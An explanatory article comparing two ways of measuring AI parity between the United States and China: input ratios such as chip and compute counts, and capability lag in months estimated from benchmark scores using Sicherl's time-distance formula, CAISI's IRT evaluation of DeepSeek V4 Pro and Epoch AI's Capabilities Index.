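# Measuring AI parity between rival states: lead time in months or ratios of inputs

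## What can it mean to say that two states are equal in AI?

Parity in artificial intelligence (AI) is rough equality between two states in their ability to build and use AI systems. The subject comes up mostly in connection with the United States and China because, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, those two countries produce the best models, do most of the research and hold most of the computing power. Some people use parity to mean that both states have similar quantities of the inputs to AI, above all specialised chips. Others usually mean that neither state's models are far behind the other's, measured in months. A state can be equal in one sense and well behind in the other, which matters to any government trying to judge whether a rival is about to overtake it.

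### What goes into a model and what comes out

Large models are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training, a long automatic process of trial and correction on examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves for weeks or more, so the term "released frontier" is useful when only public models count. According to scaling01, employees of the American company Anthropic had a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the official launch.

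Developers need four things to build such a model: compute, algorithms, data and researchers. Compute is the computing power for training and running the model, which analysts count in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. Algorithms are the methods of training and running the model, and better ones reach the same result with fewer operations. Data are the text, code, images and worked solutions that the model learns from. Researchers find the algorithms and decide how to use the compute. Compute is the easiest of the four to count because chips are physical goods. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most of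 this computing.

The outputs of AI development are capabilities, such as writing software or proving theorems, which researchers measure with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Each benchmark covers a narrow skill and stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right, so analysts often combine many benchmarks into a single index.

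### Parity as a ratio and parity as a lag

On the first definition, two states are equal when their input ratio (one state's quantity of some input divided by the other's) is close to one. CSIS argues that compute should be the main unit of measurement in the competition between the United States and China, and it projected about three American AI chips for every Chinese one at the end of 2025.

The comparison also depends on which chips are counted. The same CSIS paper that adds up national totals argues that they are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match American laboratories, and it can probably manage this for now with a much smaller national stock. If that is right, a state could have a third as many chips nationally and still be at parity in its largest single project. The ratio of totals is still informative because chips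 also run finished models. In a real contest, scaling01 points out, the number and quality of chips would limit how many copies of a model a state could run and how fast they would work.

The second definition concerns outputs. The lag is the number of months between one side reaching some level of capability and the other side reaching it. For the leader, this is its lead time. Two states are at parity if the lag is small, though "small" has no natural value, whereas the natural value for a ratio is one.

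Lead time can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. People usually quote the backward-looking lag, as scaling01 observes, because the forward-looking one is a forecast that depends on assumptions about future compute, talent and how much AI itself will help with research.

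Both figures also depend on the skill being measured. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, matched the best American models at writing efficient code for GPUs, but it still trailed a seven-month-old American model on a benchmark of very hard mathematics. So "the lag" means a lag on some test or some average of tests.

### One graph, two distances

These quantities can be compared on a graph with time on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each state has a rising curve, and the leader's curve lies above and to the left of the follower's. The capability gap is the vertical distance between the curves on a given date, which is the difference in scores between the two sides' best models that day. The lag is the horizontal distance between the curves at a given score.

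Suppose both states' scores rise by 2 points a month and the follower is 12 points behind, a lag of six months. If both speed up to 4 points a month on the same day, the gap stays at 12 points, but after three months the backward-looking lag has halved to three months.

The general idea is much older than the debate about AI. The Slovenian economist Pavle Sicherl developed it to compare living standards, first in *Time-Distance as a Dynamic Measure of Disparities in Social and Economic Development* (1973) and then more fully in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987). He called the horizontal measure "time distance" and argued that economists had looked almost exclusively at vertical ones. His "ex-post" and "ex-ante" time distances are the backward-looking and forward-looking lags.

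He also worked out how the two directions convert into each other when both quantities grow exponentially. Let *R* be the leader's quantity divided by the follower's on some date, and let the leader's quantity have grown at a continuous rate *r*₁. Going back *S* years shrinks the leader's quantity by a factor of e^(*r*₁*S*), and the backward-looking lag is the *S* for which this factor equals *R*. Hence:

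backward-looking lag = ln *R* / *r*₁

forward-looking lag = ln *R* / *r*₂

where *r*₂ is the follower's future growth rate. When the curves are straight lines, the lag is simply the gap divided by the yearly increase. In every version the growth rate is in the denominator. A twofold ratio is therefore worth about 23 years if the quantity grows by 3 percent a year, and one year if it doubles annually.

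A given ratio represents a longer time lag when the measure grows slowly. In the European Union, women's life expectancy exceeds men's by less than 7 percent, yet *S-Time-Distance* (2018), a paper from the University of Ljubljana, puts the time distance at 26 years, because life expectancy rises slowly. AI inputs and test scores both grow fast, so a large ratio can correspond to a short lag.

The ratio and the time distance can also move in opposite directions, as Sicherl showed with the hourly pay of men and women in Finnish manufacturing. Men earned 1.42 times as much as women in 1970 and 1.31 times as much in 1981, so the ratio fell. But the time distance, measured at the average wage, grew from 5.3 years to 23.1, because real wages had almost stopped growing in the second half of the 1970s. Men had reached the 1981 average wage by late 1972, while women, at the rate wages were then growing,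 would reach it only in 1996.

The 23-year figure depends heavily on that extrapolation and probably overstates how much the lag grew. Sicherl's wage series also allows a comparison without a forecast. Women earned in 1970 what men had earned in 1960, and in 1981 what men had earned in 1970, so the lag still grew, but only from ten years to eleven.

*A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators* (Sicherl, 1999) gives a cleaner example, comparing the number of internet hosts (connected computers) per 10,000 inhabitants in Finland and Slovenia. Finland had 8.8 times as many as Slovenia at the end of 1996 and 8.0 times as many in August 1999, so by that measure Slovenia was slowly catching up. Over the same period, Slovenia's backward-looking lag, the time since Finland had been at Slovenia's current level, grew from 2.9 years to 4.8. Growth had slowed in both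 countries, and Slovenia took two and two-thirds years to make the gains Finland had made in about eight months of 1994. Sicherl warns that the data may exaggerate the Slovenian slowdown, but the lag would still grow as the ratio fell if the slowdown were milder.

These examples compare one quantity with itself, wages with wages and hosts with hosts. In the usual argument about AI parity, one party cites a *ratio* of *inputs* and the other a *lag* in *outputs*, so they differ in both what they measure and how they express the gap. A gap in chips can also be expressed as a lag, by measuring how long ago the leader had as many as the follower has now. Converting that into a lag in capability requires some account of how much capability an extra unit of compute adds.

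### Two followers of one leader

Imagine a leading state and two others that want to be its equals. State A has as many chips as the leader and equally good researchers, but it began its programme six months later, and its models are six months behind. State B has a third of the leader's chips, but it studies and copies each new model the leader releases and has something similar two months later.

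A matches the leader on input ratio but is clearly behind on lag, while B is far behind on input ratio but nearly level on lag. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things, and the difference would show as soon as circumstances changed. If the leader stopped releasing its models, B would lose its source and have to continue with a third of the chips, while A would be barely affected. If instead both followers had to deploy their current models immediately on a large scale, B would have the better model, but A could run about three times as many copies of a model of the same size.

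### Why rivals care which measure is in use

How rival states define equality in AI can affect whether they can make a deal at all, for reasons that come from the theory of war. For an outside observer, the choice of definition might be a matter of taste.

War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle there is always some division of those things that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the ways in which even rational states could fail to agree on one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced these to two. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem. No authority above states can enforce a bargain, so a state can rely on a promise only if the other will still have an interest in keeping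 it.

A shift in power can lead to war. In Powell's model, two states divide a stream of benefits, one "pie" in each period, and either can fight to lock in a share. In an invented example with yearly periods, the declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance from next year on, and war permanently destroys a tenth of every pie. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 45 percent of the pie every year (half of the remaining 90). If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole pie. From next year the rising state could get 63 percent by fighting (70 percent of 90), so it won't accept less, and the declining state will be left with at most 37 percent. If the declining state cares enough about the long run, it will prefer 45 percent every year to one whole pie followed by 37 percent every year, so it will attack.

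This leaves both sides worse off than if they had split the undamaged pie evenly every year. The rising state would gladly promise such a split today, but the declining state knows that the rising state would be strong enough to demand more next year.

If states value the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for war in this case is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the shift in the probability of victory from one period to the next and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.10, so the condition holds. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same 20 points moved over ten years, 2 points at a time, the left side would be only 0.018 each year. The condition would then not hold, and the inability to commit need not lead to war.

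Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the pursuit of human-level AI could tempt states into war, to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a 2025 essay, makes the stronger claim that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops AI far beyond human ability. The argument is weakest on Δ, because Powell's result requires a large, fast change in each side's chance of winning, and nobody has measured how much a few months' lead in AI changes that chance.

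Still, the model shows that a nervous government would want to know how strong the other side will be, and how soon. It can't work that out from today's lag alone, as the two invented followers show. B is only two months behind, but it has a third of the leader's chips and depends on access that the leader could cut off. If B expects to fall further behind, it is in the position of Powell's declining state. It has little reason to trust an agreement that relies on the leader's restraint later on, and some reason to refuse one or to act while it is still close. A is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader. If A can use them to progress faster than the leader, the roles are reversed and the leader stands to lose its advantage. An official of the leading state would worry more about B after looking only at the lag, but more about A after looking only at the chips.

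Private information makes this worse, because each government has to estimate the other's position from outside. CSIS expects China to hide strengths as well as weaknesses, for example by placing large computing clusters at industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. It suggests that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen. This is a guess about future behaviour, but an error of that size would be much larger than a lag of a few months, and a chip count that missed the hidden clusters would also be wrong.

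## How large is the gap in inputs, and how many months should it be worth?

Estimates of the American lead over China in compute run from about 3 to 1 to almost 50 to 1, mostly because analysts count different things. Some count chips and others computing power, and some count what a country's companies own while others count what they produce in a year. The choice also affects estimates of the lead in months, because a short formula converts any ratio of compute into months.

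### Chips, computing power and money

CSIS got its ratio of about three to one by counting chips, regardless of their speed. It projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) and China would have 4.6 million. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are H20s and B20s, which Nvidia adapted for the Chinese market under American export controls. An H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the speed of an H100, Nvidia's top chip of 2022, according to figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. So the gap in computing power is wider than three to one, as CSIS acknowledges.

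Analysts compare computing power by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do arithmetic at the same speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent. The ratio is about 14 to 1 before counting other American owners.

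This count leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to include both and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 0.9 million of these come from Chinese chipmakers, a little under half a million each from legal imports and smuggling, and about 1 million from rentals. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If American users had access to all the rest, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would be about 6 to 1, and ChinaTalk's range would put it between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1.

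ChinaTalk's figure is uncertain. News of a single smuggling case led ChinaTalk to raise its central estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. In a companion article, ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese laboratories and services need and also reached about 2.8 million, but the author admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement adds only a little confidence. Chinese firms could also quickly lose access to the chips they rent. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules for Asian data centres that rent to Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Losing all the rented chips would raise the ratio from about 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

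Counting by location gives a similar answer to ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives American firms a larger share, 96 percent of world capacity in late 2025. But this is the share of computing power that comes from chips by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, whoever bought them, so an Nvidia chip in a Beijing data centre counts as American.

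Annual production shows where these stocks are heading. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compares Nvidia with Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected, they would provide only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On McGuire's middle assumptions, the figure would be under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

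Epoch AI reached a similar figure in September 2026 by modelling Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits its production. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. But Nvidia's chips are about seven times as powerful on paper, so in H100-equivalents the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or roughly 25 to 1. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the US will produce 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026, assuming that no chips reach China through exports or smuggling. The range is wide because the newest American chips run faster at lower numerical precision, and IFP's result depends on which precision it uses.

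Production ratios exaggerate the gap in what the two countries can use, since China also buys chips. Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, reports an estimate that an American export rule of January 2026 could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so these would match Huawei's output for the year. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the imports. For now the American share of new supply seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying Epoch AI's trade data, puts it at 60 to 63 percent a year in 2022–2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

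Comparing companies gives a closer view of the laboratories that build models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, so this ratio probably overstates the gap between the two countries' best-equipped developers.

No other input has a gap this large. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. Epoch AI doubts this for talent, because American laboratories can hire the most sought-after researchers and pay junior ones about twice as much as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Neither McGuire nor Epoch AI gives a ratio that could be used in a formula, which is one reason the debate about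 inputs is mostly about chips.

### Could one laboratory be enough?

CSIS argues that one well-equipped laboratory could be enough for China, and compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a state needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival. CSIS judged that China could already assemble 100,000 GPUs, the number it gave for the leading American training runs, and could possibly follow American laboratories to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 and beyond. But it expects this approach to fail in the long run, because a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips won't be enough if one training run needs millions of chips by 2030.

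Later data allow a rough test. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Chinese companies' 5 percent of the world total comes to about 1 million. A single Chinese laboratory given all of those chips would have had somewhat less than Anthropic and about 60 percent as much as OpenAI. The gap between the countries' largest laboratories would then have been less than 2 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 between the countries themselves. This supports CSIS, though every other Chinese company would have had only smuggled and rented chips.

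CSIS sets the bar too low, however, when it asks whether China can match the largest training run. AI laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments rather than the final run. A laboratory with little more than enough chips for that run could train a large model, but it would have trouble running the experiments needed to decide what to train. The argument also assumes that only China would pool its chips. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is used by others besides the leading laboratories. The five largest American developers together used about 6 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the United States has far more left to pool if it decided to.

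### From a ratio to a number of months

The quantity to compare is effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much of it as the follower, and the leader's amount grows by a factor *g* every year. Sicherl's formula for the backward-looking lag then becomes:

lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

Here ln *g* replaces the continuous growth rate. If the follower grows by the same factor, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal.

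The growth rate of training compute is fairly well known. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth of the largest training runs at four to five times a year, and McGuire gives 4.2 times for frontier runs since 2018. The rate of algorithmic progress is less certain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites two studies of image recognition. In one, the compute needed for a fixed result fell by 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. In the other, which runs to 2022, it halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. The rate for language models may well differ from both.

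If, in round numbers, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, then *g* is 15. The lags below are calculated from these assumed rates, and nobody has measured them. A tenfold advantage is worth about 10 months, a threefold advantage about 5 months, and a 10 percent advantage about 13 days. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, *g* is 30 and the tenfold advantage is worth about 8 months.

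Applied to the published ratios, the formula gives:

| What is counted | Ratio, US to China | Lag if *g* = 15 | Lag if *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of any speed, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 3 | 5 months | 4 months |
| Computing power by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 7 months | 6 months |
| Computing power including smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | 6 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Spending on compute in 2025, Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Epoch AI) | 10 | 10 months | 8 months |
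| Computing power owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 14 | 12 months | 9 months |
| Output in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei (Epoch AI) | 25 | 14 months | 11 months |

The ratios differ by a factor of eight and the lags by a factor of less than three, because the logarithm compresses large ratios. At *g* = 15, each further tenfold advantage adds only ten months. Anthropic has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its export controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures. At *g* = 15, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold advantage in effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold one. The 12-month lead is within reach of the ratios in the table. The 24-month lead would require American laboratories to have much better algorithms as well as more chips, or progress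 to slow down.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes both sides grow equally fast. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's only fourfold, and both used the same algorithms, a ratio of 10 to 1 would become 12.5 to 1 after one year and almost 20 to 1 after three. The backward-looking lag would rise more slowly, from 10 months to 11 and then to 13.

The growth rate should also describe the same quantity as the ratio. Fivefold growth describes the largest training runs. It fits OpenAI reasonably well, since Epoch AI estimates that the company's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole, so national stocks grow more slowly, and a ratio between them corresponds to more months of growth than the table shows. Each lag in the table is best read as the lag between the two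 countries' leading laboratories if they differed by that ratio.

Another assumption is that both sides use equally good algorithms. This was closer to the truth when companies published their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the follower's algorithms are a third as efficient, a tenfold gap in chips becomes a thirtyfold gap in effective compute, and the lag grows from 10 months to 15.

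The formula also assumes that effective compute determines capability, but real models don't always fit this assumption. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. It also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. Under the formula, a tenfold ratio should have meant a ten-month lead, but DeepSeek followed within a few months and came close on at least some benchmarks, because OpenAI had shown that the new method worked and others could then reconstruct it.

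Two results are reliable despite these faults. First, faster progress makes a given advantage in compute worth less time, but the effect is mild. Doubling *g* from 15 to 30 shortens the lag by only a fifth. Second, states with nearly equal inputs should be nearly level. A 10 percent advantage in chips is worth less than two weeks, far less than the time it takes to train a large model.

So if two states have similar amounts of compute and one is six months ahead, its lead must come from something else. It could have started earlier or have a secret method, neither of which would show up in a count of chips. An earlier start matters because researchers need months to learn to use their chips and then train a model. A secret technique that triples efficiency is worth as much as three times the chips, or about five months at *g* = 15, until the rival has it too.

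### Why the largest investors arrive first

Pilz and colleagues explain why falling training costs help small developers without removing the leader's advantage. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021.

In their model, the price of hardware determines how many operations a developer can buy with a given budget, and the algorithms determine the level of performance those operations yield. As operations get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

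They then imagine developers with large, medium and small budgets, and a "Capability X" that appears once a model passes some level of performance. As efficiency improves, the developer with the large budget reaches that level first. Later the medium budget is enough, and eventually a private individual can afford it. By then the largest developer has a better model, because each improvement that made X cheaper also improved its own next model. Dangerous capabilities should mostly reach developers in the same order, so those with the largest budgets are likely to encounter them first.

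A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget gets Capability X when efficiency has risen tenfold. Pilz and colleagues hold budgets constant in their basic model, so only efficiency grows. They report that hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years. At that rate, and with algorithms improving threefold a year, the formula above gives a lag of about 19 months. The lag would be only 10 months if the follower's compute also grew fivefold a year, so keeping up depends largely on being able to keep spending more.

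Their paper also describes what happens when its simplifying assumptions fail. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best algorithms private, and both lengthen the lead. Access to the leader's models shortens it, whether the leader publishes the parameters, loses them to spies or sells access. The lead also disappears when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra compute barely improves on that, so the follower catches up however large the ratio of inputs is. The paper's model is purely conceptual, and the slopes of its curves aren't based on data, so it supports a claim about who arrives first but gives little indication of how long the others wait.

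### What a laboratory with a tenth of the compute can make up

Epoch AI asks whether laboratories with a tenth of the leader's compute can catch up by using it more efficiently. A technique helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leader, because if both save the same share of compute, the gap remains tenfold.

Laboratories with less compute could try to invent better algorithms. Scarcity gives them a reason to, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known efficiency improvements. But testing an idea takes compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models), save more compute when the training run is larger. Epoch AI therefore expects richer laboratories to innovate at least as fast. The record so far supports this, since Google invented the transformer and OpenAI built the first reasoning model, which works through a problem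 at length before answering.

Laboratories that are behind could instead copy the leader's ideas, which can work quickly. Within seven months, and with little public information, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team's program scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. But even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They wouldn't need to do this if copying gave them most of the answers. Leaders can also copy from the laboratories behind them, especially those that publish their work.

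The most useful shortcut is training on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that this can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It concludes that Chinese laboratories probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, but says a large algorithmic breakthrough could prove it wrong. It suspects that the compute gap between Chinese and American laboratories has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the lag in capability hasn't grown much. It doesn't expect the compute gap to narrow much in the next two or three years.

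This is roughly consistent with how far behind Chinese models have been. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, which at *g* = 15 corresponds to a fivefold gap in effective compute. To narrow a tenfold gap in spending to fivefold, Chinese laboratories would have had to save about half the compute they would otherwise have needed, a smaller saving than Epoch AI thinks possible. But this is a weak check, because the result depends on the values chosen for *g* and the starting gap. If *g* is 30, seven months corresponds to a sevenfold gap, and the saving is only about a quarter. If *g* is 15 but the starting gap is the 14-to-1 ratio of computing power owned, the saving is nearly two-thirds.

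## How is a lead in months calculated from test scores?

Epoch AI calculated an average lag of seven months for Chinese models using only benchmark scores and release dates. To calculate a lag this way, an analyst chooses a set of benchmarks, places all the models on one scale of capability, traces each country's best score over time, and measures how many months apart the two lines reach the same score. Each step involves choices, and several of them can change the result by months.

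### One scale for many tests

Averaging each model's benchmark scores doesn't produce a usable scale, because testers rarely run every model on every benchmark and a gap of 5 percentage points means more near 100 percent than near 50. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, needed a better scale when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, in April. Its September 2025 evaluation of older DeepSeek models had reported only differences in scores. For example, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Converting that difference into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

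For V4 Pro, CAISI borrowed from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. IRT estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI used the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

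where *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. With one more unit of capability the chance is 73 percent, and with two more it is 88 percent.

CAISI estimated each model's capability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together, by finding the values that best explained a table of how each model did on each task. The fit rates a task as hard if only strong models solve it, and a model as strong if it solves hard tasks. Only the difference between θ and δ affects the probability that a model solves a task, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

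CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally and held every model to the same limits on how much text it could process. Two benchmarks were held out, so developers had little chance to train on the questions. These were the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

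| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
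| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Capability in Elo points | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

CAISI expresses capability in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro. In the one-parameter model, the odds of success on a task, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty, δ, cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capability, θ. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. CAISI's rule of thumb, a factor of 3 for every 200 points, is rounded and gives 12.5.

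Fourteen times the odds means that if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. The difference looks smaller on a whole benchmark, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance on half the tasks and a 90 percent chance on the rest, for a score of 50 percent. GPT-5.5 would then have a 61 percent chance on the hard tasks and a 99 percent chance on the easy ones, for a score of 80 percent. This is close to the actual results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but not on FrontierScience, where GPT-5.5 was only 5 percentage points ahead.

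### How V4 Pro came out eight months behind

The backward-looking lag depends on when an American model first performed as well as V4 Pro does now, so GPT-5.5's score doesn't directly affect it. CAISI's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also plotted the best American and Chinese models over time, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and fitted a trend line to each country's frontier. The American frontier tended to lead by roughly eight months on that graph too.

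The margin of error in V4 Pro's score hardly affects this result. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points between August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the lead by about two weeks.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the disagreement. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests) by at most 5 percentage points. It lost by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity benchmark.

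Weighting the domains equally makes those losses count for more. Going by the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity benchmark are each the only benchmark in their domain, so each has three times the weight of any one mathematics contest. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only part of the tasks.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them to make V4 Pro look bad. The held-out tests also deserve to be taken seriously. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Still, how much weight to give each benchmark is a judgement, and someone who cared mostly about mathematics and science would probably get a shorter lag from the same data.

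An analyst can avoid part of this problem by giving a separate lag for each domain. In July 2026, for example, CAISI judged that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

A lag in capability also does not account for cost, which affects how many copies of a model a state can run. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found similar in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's across the seven.

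### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies IRT to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this formula:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. CAISI's formula has no slope, which amounts to assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

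Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2). When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at ranking models close to its own difficulty but of little use outside that narrow range.

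The ECI can also be calculated when many results are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the method and applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose an old model and an intermediate one were both tested on benchmark X, and the intermediate one and a new one were both tested on benchmark Y. The old and new models have no benchmark in common, but the intermediate model's scores show how the two benchmarks compare. One scale can therefore cover several years, even though most benchmarks stop being useful sooner than that.

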